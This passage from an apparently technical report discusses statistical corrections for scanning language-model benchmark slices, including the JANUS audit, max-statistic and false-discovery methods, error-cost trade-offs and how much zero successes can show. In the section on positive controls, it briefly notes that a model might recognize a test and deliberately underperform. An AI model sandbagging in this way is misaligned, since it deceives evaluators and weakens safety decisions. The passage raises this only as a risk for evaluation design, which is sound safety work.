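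To provide that protection, they simulate the largest test statistic over all the listed subgroups, using random weights as in the multiplier bootstrap. They then set the cut-off so that the search reports a subgroup in at most, say, 5% of trials in which the treatment helps every subgroup by at least a clinically chosen amount. An evaluator scanning slices could similarly limit how often the search raises an alarm when no slice has gained more than five percentage points, so that small gains across the benchmark rarely cause one.

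An alarm from this procedure still overstates the effect, because the search picked the subgroup for its extreme result. In the example of eight questions, the best set of six averages 1.9 net wins even when neither model is better. León and Anderson estimate this inflation by repeating the selection on randomly reweighted data, then subtract the average excess. They call a subgroup harmed only if a lower bound on the corrected effect indicates harm. In simulations where the treatment neither helped nor harmed the subgroup they had planted, they called a subgroup harmed in at most 1% of the trials that reported one.

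The limit on false reports holds for forest search because its list of subgroups comes only from the patients' characteristics. If a method uses the outcomes to propose subgroups, the calibration corrects for choosing among those subgroups but not for using the outcomes to propose them. The same gap remains if a reader proposes ten slices from the transcripts and the evaluator calibrates the search over those ten.

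## Tests of the correction on language-model results

A few studies from 2026 have applied the max-statistic, or closely related methods, to language-model results. The most similar to a slice scan is JANUS, a procedure Repantis and colleagues designed to find where a model's errors concentrate. It looks for ordinary weaknesses rather than dangerous capabilities, but the statistical problem is the same.

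### An audit with a known answer

The main test of JANUS used the renewal-code task described earlier, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 looked up codes in linked tables. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. A program checked each answer for an exact match, so judge bias could not create differences between slices.

Repantis and colleagues built five properties into the questions: a long chain of lookups, an indirect question that starts from a staff badge, distracting rows with similar names, needed rows near the ends of the tables, and flat formatting. These properties and five combinations of them formed a family of ten overlapping slices. They included the long chain to make questions harder, so the audit had at least one real pattern to find.

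JANUS works on a random half of the questions, the discovery set, and keeps the other half as a holdout. In the discovery set it calculates each property's lift, here for errors instead of successes. It then creates 200 decoys by picking a property at random each time and shuffling its yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy is as large as the slice it came from but has no real connection to the errors. For any threshold on the size of the lift, JANUS estimates the share of selected properties that are false:

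(decoys above the threshold × 10/200) / properties above the threshold.

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. For example, six properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys also pass, because 12 × 10/200 is 0.6, and 0.6/6 is 10%. JANUS confirms a selected property if its lift in the holdout has the same sign and is at least ten percentage points.

It confirmed six patterns:

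| Slice | Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Lift, discovery | Lift, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, flat formatting | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
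| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six slices involve the long chain, and in at least two of those, the other feature does not raise the error rate further. Long-chain questions with similar names had an error rate of 62.5%, compared with 67.5% for the other long-chain questions. Flat formatting also went with fewer errors among long-chain questions. Both slices stand out only because they contain long-chain questions and the comparison group contains mostly short-chain ones.

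### How the max-statistic compared with other rules

Repantis and colleagues ran several standard rules on the same discovery set, including maxT with 499,999 shuffles of the errors and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. For ten properties, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most r/10 of the chosen level, and selects the first r properties.

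| Rule | Properties selected |
|---|---|
| Separate tests at 5%, no correction | 4 |
| MaxT at 5% | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 6 |
| JANUS at 10% | 6 |

Every selected property also passed the holdout check. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% selected more properties than uncorrected tests did because its cutoff rises with the number of selections. With six selections, the cutoff is 6/10 of 10%, or 6%, so two of the six properties must have had p-values between 5% and 6%, above the 5% cutoff for an ordinary test of a single slice chosen in advance.

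MaxT selected the three slices with the largest lifts. The third, which combines three properties, contained only about ten of the 80 discovery questions. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% did not select it, so its uncorrected p-value must have been above 1.5%. Bonferroni's correction would therefore have given more than 15%, while maxT gave 5% or less. The likely reason is that the scan used raw lift, which varies most by chance in small slices. The nine larger slices seldom reached a lift of 44 points in the shuffled data, so they added little to the smallest slice's p-value. When Repantis and colleagues repeated the JANUS analysis with 200 different splits of the same results, this slice was the least stable of the six. It was confirmed in 132 splits, compared with all 200 for the long chain.

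The lack of a claim to strong control, noted earlier, matters here because the long chain plainly has an effect.

No rule selected anything on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The MuSiQue sample had 150 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with seven properties to test. The LongBench v2 sample had 115 questions about documents short enough to include, with 41 properties. With so few questions, JANUS would usually miss a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the errors were random. By contrast, SliceLine, a program that searches for slices with high error rates, found one on LongBench v2 by combining three properties. The model failed 93% of the questions in that slice, compared with 51% of all questions.

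### False selections when no pattern exists

To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors within the discovery and holdout sets 50,000 times and ran JANUS and Benjamini-Hochberg on each shuffled audit. Any pattern found this way is false. The table gives the percentage of audits with at least one:

| Audit | Benjamini-Hochberg, selected | JANUS, selected | Benjamini-Hochberg, confirmed | JANUS, confirmed |
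|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal codes | 5.4 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.6 | 9.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6 | 23.0 | 1.4 | 8.5 |

When every pattern is false, the false discovery rate is the chance of selecting anything, so a rule that held it to 10% would select something in at most 10% of these audits. JANUS exceeded that on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys there. If one property's lift is larger than every decoy's, the estimated share of false selections is zero and the property passes. If the lifts of all 41 properties and 100 decoys were drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest would belong to a property 41/141 of the time, or 29%. The observed rate was a little lower, presumably because the properties overlap. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate to 9.8%, and using 41 raised it to 40.4%.

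The replays did not include maxT, but its rate would be at most 5% because the replays use the same shuffle that sets its threshold. Each JANUS decoy is a single shuffled slice instead of a whole shuffled scan, so the procedure needs many decoys to show how large the best of 41 can be by chance.

Selection can exaggerate an estimate, as one LongBench v2 pattern shows. In a separate analysis of 34 properties, the model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on texts with many names and similar phrases. The p-value was 0.8% for this property alone and 28% after a Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for all 34. In the holdout, the difference shrank to 5 points. The six renewal-code patterns that passed the same analysis shrank much less, from an average of 46 points to 34. A true difference on LongBench v2 remains possible, but most of the original 36 points was probably luck.

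### A change in one task

JANUS compares slices of one model's results, whereas *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with compressed copies of itself. The copies are cheaper to run but may give worse answers. The paper's test resembles a scan of a new model against a reference model, except that it checks for declines in performance.

The test scores each of six benchmark tasks by dividing its net losses by the square root of its number of disagreements, the scale recommended earlier for slices of different sizes. It then compares the largest of the six scores with the largest that appears when coin flips decide every disagreement.

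The test flagged a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to eight bits. Its accuracy over all 25,282 items was only 0.11 percentage points lower than the original's, and a test on the pooled results gave a p-value of 21%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it got 17 questions wrong that the original got right, and four right that the original got wrong. The p-value for GPQA was 0.36% alone, 2.2% after Bonferroni's correction and 1.4% with the max-statistic. The max-statistic's p-value is lower than Bonferroni's because pass/fail scores take only certain values, and the other five tasks reach GPQA's score by chance less often than GPQA does. Overlap cannot explain the difference, because the tasks share no questions.

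The evidence for this loss is still weak. The max-statistic corrected for the six tasks but not for the 13 compressed versions of several models in the main comparison. If none of those versions had become worse, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 1.4% or less is about 16%, assuming independence.

Kübler and colleagues also reran the original Llama model in four ways that should not affect its quality, such as on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores changed, but the max-statistic p-values were all above 70%. Four reruns are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, but in none of them did the test flag the small random changes between runs of the same model.

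In simulations with up to 20 tasks, the max-statistic had the most power when one task was affected, and the pooled test had the most when all tasks were affected. A dangerous-capability scan is usually meant to detect an effect on one task. Kübler and colleagues warn that the result depends on how the evaluator groups subtasks, which is another reason to fix the slices in advance. They also flip coins separately for each task, so overlapping slices would need one shared flip per item.

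### Why the gain is small when comparing models

Most of the remaining evidence comes from comparisons among many models or prompts. For the statistics program evalstats, Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 models or prompts on the same test items and compared ten corrections with no correction. Power here means the chance that the best model differs significantly from every other model.

The "max-T" and "Romano-Wolf" methods in the table are the single-step and step-down max-statistic, computed by resampling items with replacement. "Westfall-Young" uses permutations. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's with logic instead of resampling: among three models, if A differs from B, then C can equal at most one of them, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. For pass/fail results, the percentages were:

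| Method | False alarms, 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 21.9 |
| Shaffer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 22.8 |
| Max-T | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 22.8 |
| Westfall-Young | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 22.9 |

The best resampling methods had only about one percentage point more power than Holm's procedure, and Shaffer's procedure matched them. The differences were just as small for continuous scores, where the power of the same five methods ranged from 40.4% to 41.6%.

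Comparisons between pairs of models are too weakly correlated for the max-statistic to improve much on Bonferroni's correction. If the models' scores are equally variable and equally correlated, two comparisons that share a model have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and all others are uncorrelated. With twenty models, which form 190 pairs, the 5% threshold for the largest difference in large samples is then 3.54 standard errors, compared with 3.65 under Bonferroni. Results on slices that share most of their items can be much more strongly correlated, so these simulations are weak evidence about the gain in a slice scan.

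The tests also show when resampling can be unreliable. Westfall-Young's rate at 50 items was 6.9%, above the 5% target. A valid shuffle cannot produce this, so either the program or the simulated data must have departed from the method's assumptions. On real benchmark results with ten items, Romano-Wolf's rate was 7.8%. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or whenever any model has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had one success on the 22 targets of Sandbox Bench, so Shaffer's procedure would apply. The warning against Romano-Wolf in these cases applies to resampling with replacement, not to swapping results within items.

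Mandujano Reyes found similarly little room for improvement in simulations of four models answering the same 400 questions. When the models were equally good, uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false alarm in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The rate would be 26.5% if the tests were independent, but comparisons that share a model tend to produce false alarms together. Bonferroni's correction reduced the rate to 4.2%, and a correction that accounted perfectly for the overlap could have raised it only to 5%.

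Even a small gain can change the result when a p-value is close to the cutoff. Among the six real models in the same paper, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did with Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. In another valid analysis, one of those three pairs had a p-value of 0.34%, just above Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.33%. If the six models were equally variable, the max-statistic cutoff would be about 0.44%, and the difference would be significant.

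*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) is the largest check on real results. It compares up to 15 models on four benchmarks, with 2,365 items from each, using a max-statistic threshold calculated from the estimated correlations between comparisons. Each pair of models was compared twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two, which made 210 comparisons on the largest benchmark. The threshold for that benchmark was 3.51 standard errors, about 4% below Bonferroni's 3.67. When Li and Ni shuffled the model labels within each item, 5% to 7% of the shuffled benchmarks had at least one false alarm. With 200 shuffles per benchmark, these rates are consistent with the 5% target.

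The same study found a problem that no correction for multiple tests addresses. Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, when the prompt had no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it had two. Both differences were significant after correction. But when Li and Ni presented those examples to Llama as earlier turns of a conversation instead of one block of text, its accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. A significant slice in a capability scan could likewise reflect the prompt format, and the threshold would not detect this.

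### A search inside a model

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used the max-statistic in a search of 1,089 locations inside Mistral-7B. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, small components that move information between words. Robbani tested whether any location represents demographic groups as similar when their answers to real opinion surveys are similar. The test used a rank correlation and covered six types of groups, such as combinations of age and political party.

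For the max-statistic test, Robbani shuffled the group labels in the survey data 2,000 times and recorded the correlation of the best of the 1,024 heads each time. The best head in shuffled data had an average correlation of 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type of group, so a correlation of 0.3 would have been unremarkable. The 5% thresholds ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. The best head in the real data exceeded the threshold for all six types, with adjusted p-values from below 0.05% to 1.55%. Its correlation was still an overestimate. For age and party, it was 0.74 in the data used to choose the head but about 0.6 in held-out data.

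A second experiment shows that a max-statistic correction can fail if the shuffle is wrong. Robbani replaced one group's internal activity with another's, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's answers moved toward the second group's real opinions. Each type of group had 240 measurements, from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. When the shuffle treated the 240 measurements as separate units, the best of the 32 layers was significant for four of the six types, with p-values as low as 0.05%. When Robbani instead flipped the signs of all 20 measurements in a pair together, none was significant, and the smallest p-value was 6.6%. Both analyses corrected for the search over layers, but the first ignored the clustering of measurements within pairs. The second had little power with only 12 pairs, so some effects may be real.

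The result came from layer 11, which Robbani had already singled out in the first experiment. The same statistic had a p-value of 0.2% as a test of that layer alone, and correcting for the search across 32 layers raised it to 6.6%. Bonferroni's correction would have given about 6%, so the max-statistic was no improvement here.

### The test that is still missing

None of these studies scans a large family of overlapping slices on a dangerous-capability benchmark. The largest family of overlapping slices was the 41 properties on LongBench v2, with 115 questions. The larger families consisted of pairs of models or parts of a network.

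All the measured false-alarm rates come from data in which nothing differed, so they test only weak control. In Arawjo's results, max-T and Romano-Wolf have identical false-alarm rates at every sample size, as they must when all the models are equal. No one measured how often a real gain in hacking would cause a false alarm about biology. The proof of strong control covers that case if the shuffle is valid. But dangerous-capability benchmarks often have few items, low success rates and clusters of related tasks, which make it harder to find a shuffle that is both valid and useful.

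An evaluator could run the missing test with few resources. Running the same model twice on a benchmark and scanning the differences would show how often the procedure raises an alarm when nothing has changed, much as Kübler and colleagues' reruns did for six tasks. The evaluator could then change some failures to passes in one slice of the second run and count the alarms on slices that share no items with it. Repeating this with many pairs of runs would measure the false-alarm rate when there is a real difference in another slice. Comparing the thresholds with Bonferroni's would show how much accounting for the overlap between slices lowers the threshold.

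## How strict the alarm should be, and what no alarm shows

A 5% limit on false alarms is a scientific convention, and it may be the wrong default for safety work, because a dangerous capability that testers miss may be released with the model before anyone can look for it again. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, raise this objection for studies of harmful uplift, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. They argue that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious actor past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, and that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. They ask researchers to correct leniently and to publish raw and corrected p-values together.

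However, false alarms take up the time of specialists in virology or software exploits, who are few and have to check each one. If most alarms are false, developers may ignore a real one. The size of these effects is unclear, and estimates of the harm from false alarms tend to leave them out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) counts a false alarm only as an unnecessary delay.

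An evaluator can also make the alarm more lenient and keep the correction by running maxT at 20% instead of 5% and reporting that level. Readers then know how often the scan would raise an alarm about an unchanged model. They can't get this rate from raw p-values, which don't account for the number of slices. Publishing both raw and adjusted p-values helps specialists decide what to examine first, but it also lets readers pick whichever supports their view. Hemerik warns that choosing the level after seeing the adjusted p-values can invalidate the guarantee, so the evaluator has to set the level in advance.

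### Weighing the two errors

Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, reviews ways to choose the level from the costs of the two errors, an idea that goes back to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley. One version, from clinical trials, is

expected cost = prior × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prior) × α × cost of a false alarm.

For a scan, the prior is the probability before testing that the model has a dangerous capability. The miss rate is 1 minus the power, and α is the family-wise error rate.

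Suppose the prior is 10% and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. A strict scan with an α of 5% has 30% power, and a lenient one with an α of 20% has 55% power. If a false alarm costs one unit, the strict scan has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.70 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 3.5 units, and the lenient one costs 2.4. The table adds two policies that need no scan, and a second column in which a miss is only ten times as costly:

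| Policy | Misses per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Cost per model, miss = 10 | Cost per model, miss = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Strict scan | 70 | 45 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Lenient scan | 45 | 180 | 0.63 | 2.4 |
| Treat every model as dangerous | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The lenient scan finds 25 more dangerous models than the strict scan but raises 135 more false alarms, or 5.4 for each extra find. It is therefore the better of the two if a miss is more than 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if a miss is more than 16 times as bad, treating every model as dangerous is better than using either scan. The objection to strict correction therefore also counts against the lenient scan. If misses really are 50 times as bad as false alarms, a scan this weak shouldn't decide whether to apply safeguards at all.

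Raising the scan's power helps much more than loosening its significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, at an α of 5%. For a scan that met this standard, the loss in the last column would be only 0.3 units.

Grieve gives a formula for the best α in a single test with a normally distributed statistic:

α = Φ(−ln(ω)/θ − θ/2).

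Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the size of the real effect in standard errors, and ω is the prior-weighted loss from a false alarm divided by that from a miss. In the example where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, ω is 0.9/5, or 0.18. If the real effect is only 1.1 standard errors, which gives about 30% power at the 5% level, the best α is 84%, close to raising an alarm every time. If the effect is four standard errors, the best α is 5.8%, and the test misses the effect less than 1% of the time. A strict level is therefore reasonable when the benchmark is large enough to detect the effects that matter.

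In practice, nobody knows the exact prior or exactly how much worse one error is than the other. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) calls physicists' customary five-sigma standard for a discovery unfounded as a universal rule, because the right level depends on prior belief and on how bad each error would be. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) considers using several levels instead of searching for the best one. Adjusted p-values make this easy in a slice scan. The evaluator could decide beforehand that a slice with an adjusted p-value at or below 5% leads to restrictions and that one between 5% and 20% goes to specialists for review.

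### Allowing some false alarms

Another way to be lenient is to tolerate a few false alarms among many real ones. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the expected share of false alarms. Controlling the k-FWER, the probability of at least k false alarms, allows up to k − 1. Hemerik applies these criteria to 279 possible predictors of house prices in Ames, Iowa, each at a level of 5%:

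| Method | What it limits | Predictors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Holm | Chance of any false alarm | 36 |
| Step-down 5-FWER | Chance of five or more false alarms | 37 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of false alarms | 58 |

Controlling the FDR suits a search for leads, but it can fail badly when one real change appears in many overlapping slices. Suppose a new model has become much better at hacking, which gives 18 of 100 slices tiny p-values. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% then reports a 19th slice if its p-value is at most 19/100 of 5%, or 0.95%, while Bonferroni's cutoff would be 0.05%. If the other 82 slices are unchanged and independent, more than half of such scans will report at least one of them. The FDR still stays below 5%, because one false alarm is a small share of 19 reported slices. But if the false alarm is about virology, the developer may restrict biologists for no reason,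 and the 18 correct alarms about hacking don't reduce that harm.

Hemerik explains that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the FDR when tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Comparing slices with the rest of a benchmark can violate this condition, because successes in one slice leave fewer for the others. A more conservative variant controls the FDR under any dependence.

MaxT can control the k-FWER if the evaluator records the kth-largest statistic in each shuffled column instead of the largest. This gains little when slices overlap heavily, because the second-largest value is then almost as high as the largest. The guarantee is also hard to use. If k is 4 and a scan reports five slices, the guarantee doesn't ensure that most of them are real. Hemerik notes that a procedure could report k − 1 arbitrary slices every time without violating the limit.

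A stronger alternative limits the share of false alarms with high probability, not just on average. One such method, also by Romano and Wolf, applies k-FWER control with increasing k until the possible share of false alarms becomes too high. On the bacterial data for which maxT rejected 74 hypotheses, this method rejected 201, with 95% confidence that at least 181 of those rejections were correct. An evaluator who wants a broad picture of where a model changed could use this method, but any particular slice it flags could still be a false alarm.

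### Scanning every new version

Developers test new versions repeatedly, and the 5% limit applies to each scan separately. If a developer runs twelve independent scans in a year and no version has a new capability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. At a level of 20% per scan, it is 93%. Keeping the yearly chance at 5% would require a level of about 0.43% per scan, which would greatly reduce power.

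The appropriate limit depends on the decision. A 5% level per scan is reasonable if each scan is used only to decide whether to restrict one version. Someone who looks back over the year and highlights its most striking alarm has searched all twelve scans, so the correction has to cover all of them.

The scans may also share data. If the developer compares every version with the same stored results from an old model, one unlucky run by the old model on a slice can make every later version look better on that slice. The same false alarm then recurs each month, and the repetition makes it more convincing. Running the old model again for each scan avoids this.

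Repetition also gives the evaluator more chances to find a real capability. If misses are independent, a scan with 30% power has a 34% chance of missing it three times in a row, and a scan with 55% power has a 9% chance. If the benchmark has no items that require the capability, every scan will miss it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluations can't run constantly, which also limits testing in practice.

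Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the resulting delay. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity and let r(u) be the tests' sensitivity at level u. If a model's true level y is above a danger threshold y*, the chance that testing detects the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y.

If the sensitivity r is constant, the model has to exceed the threshold by 0.69/r before detection becomes more likely than not. If no tests cover the levels just above the threshold, r is zero there however loose the alarm level is, and the evaluator will learn of the crossing only after the model has moved beyond those levels.

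### How large a difference the scan can find

The JANUS study shows how little a small benchmark can detect. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes as their three real ones and built one real pattern into each. The error rate was 40% outside the affected slice and higher inside it, and each slice contained about half the questions. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the pattern:

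| Simulated audit | Questions | Properties | 5-point difference | 10 points | 15 points | Difference needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal codes | 160 | 10 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

These figures describe JANUS's decoys and holdout check, not maxT. A method that uses all the questions for one test would do better but would still usually miss small differences. With 160 questions and ten properties, a one-sided test with a Bonferroni correction would detect a 15-point difference about a quarter of the time. The difference would have to be about 26 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

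JANUS also requires a difference of at least ten points in the holdout, which limits what it can find. By Repantis and colleagues' approximation, a true 15-point difference needs about 276 holdout questions to pass this check 80% of the time. A true difference of exactly ten points passes about half the time, however many questions there are. Smaller differences pass less often as the holdout grows, because the estimate becomes more precise. An evaluator who sets such a minimum should therefore base it on the smallest gain that would be dangerous.

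### What zero successes rule out

When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, it clearly has at least that much capability, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes. Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails all 20 items in a slice, its true success rate could still be well above zero. The exact upper confidence bound for zero successes in n independent items is

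1 − α^(1/n).

For 20 items and 95% confidence, the bound is 14%. If the evaluator wants bounds that hold for all 40 slices at once, the Bonferroni correction divides α by 40, and the bound rises to 28%. Correcting for many slices therefore weakens claims of safety as well as making alarms rarer. To bring the bound below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 items for one slice, or 666 items per slice for all 40 bounds to hold at once.

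The bound is even looser when items are related. Kaur uses a standard adjustment that divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. If the 20 items consist of five groups of four with a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as eight independent items. The 14% bound then rises to roughly 31%, although Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

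A comparison between two models has the same problem. Suppose the new model wins three of 20 items, loses two and ties on the rest. The p-value is 50%, so there is no alarm. The average gain is five percentage points, but its approximate 95% upper bound is 23 points. In such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

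*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) likewise reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, and the evaluator may claim the capability is absent only after rejecting that hypothesis. The paper also offers a sequential test, which checks results as they arrive and stops when the evidence is strong enough. This test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too little power to support the accompanying policy claims.

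For several capabilities, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Bonferroni's correction or a related one by Simes. An evaluator needs such a correction to name the individual slices that passed, but not to claim only that all 40 slices are below the threshold, provided that every slice passes its own test. If that claim is false, at least one slice is above the threshold, and its test had at most a 5% chance of passing it.

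The cost calculation determines how much evidence of absence is enough. Kaur divides the probability of a clean result from a dangerous model by its probability from an acceptable one. The result justifies deployment if this ratio is at most

1/(L × prior odds),

where L is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. With a prior of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so an L of 50 gives a limit of 0.18. When the strict scan raises no alarm, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. For the lenient scan it is 0.45/0.80, or 0.56. No alarm reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 7.6% or 5.9%, but it would have to fall to about 2%. This is why treating every model as dangerous was cheaper.

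Zero successes can be convincing when a dangerous model would succeed often. If a dangerous model would solve 10% of the items and an acceptable one 1%, zero out of 20 gives a ratio of 0.15, which is low enough. If the dangerous model would solve only 5%, the ratio is 0.44, and the evaluator needs 42 items. To estimate the dangerous model's success rate, Kaur recommends a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the evaluation doesn't detect the capability in that model, a clean result for a new model is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability. The control may also mislead if the new model recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms.

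For rare harms, the number of prompts required quickly becomes impractical. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats a miss as 100 times as bad as a delay. This regulator needs 915 prompts with no harm observed to distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that finite tests can support claims about average performance under suitable conditions, but in general can't certify that a model will follow a rule in every case. AISI says that confidence in an argument from inability should decrease as results approach the danger threshold.

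### A lenient scan followed by a strict test

An evaluator can use a lenient level without acting on every false alarm by testing in two stages. The first stage scans with maxT at 20% and produces a short list of slices. Specialists then write new items for those slices, and the evaluator tests both models on them at 5%, correcting only for the slices on the list. As with a holdout, the second test is valid even if the scan used a faulty shuffle.

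A false confirmation requires an error at both stages. If both stages are valid, the scan has at most a 20% chance of listing any unchanged slice, and the second test then has at most a 5% chance of confirming one, so the overall chance is at most 1%. An evaluator who wants an overall limit of 5% could run the second test at 25%. That would take fewer items, but the 5% limit would then depend on the first scan being valid.

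The second stage needs enough items to keep most real signals. Suppose the scan lists one slice where the new model really wins 80% of its disagreements with the old one. With 30 new disagreements, the evaluator can require at least 20 wins, which would happen by chance 4.9% of the time. The test then has 97% power. If the models disagree on a third of the items, getting 30 disagreements takes about 90 items. With 12 disagreements and a cutoff of at least eight wins, the power is still 93%, but the false-alarm rate is 19%, which is acceptable only if the evaluator relies on both stages.

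In the earlier example, following the lenient scan with the 30-disagreement test reduces false alarms per 1,000 models from 180 to 9 and raises misses only from 45 to 46. The expected loss is 0.47 units if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 2.3 if it is 50 times as bad, both lower than with the lenient scan alone. These figures leave out the burden of writing the new items and of any temporary restrictions during the second test. At a ratio of 50, treating every model as dangerous still gives a lower expected loss, because the second test can't recover signals that the scan missed.

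Failing the second test doesn't show that a slice is safe. The new model must win 20 of the 30 disagreements to reach the cutoff, but a model with a true win rate of 75% would win 19 or fewer about one time in ten. Before lifting any temporary restrictions, the evaluator should check whether the new results rule out a dangerous gain, and collect more items if they don't.
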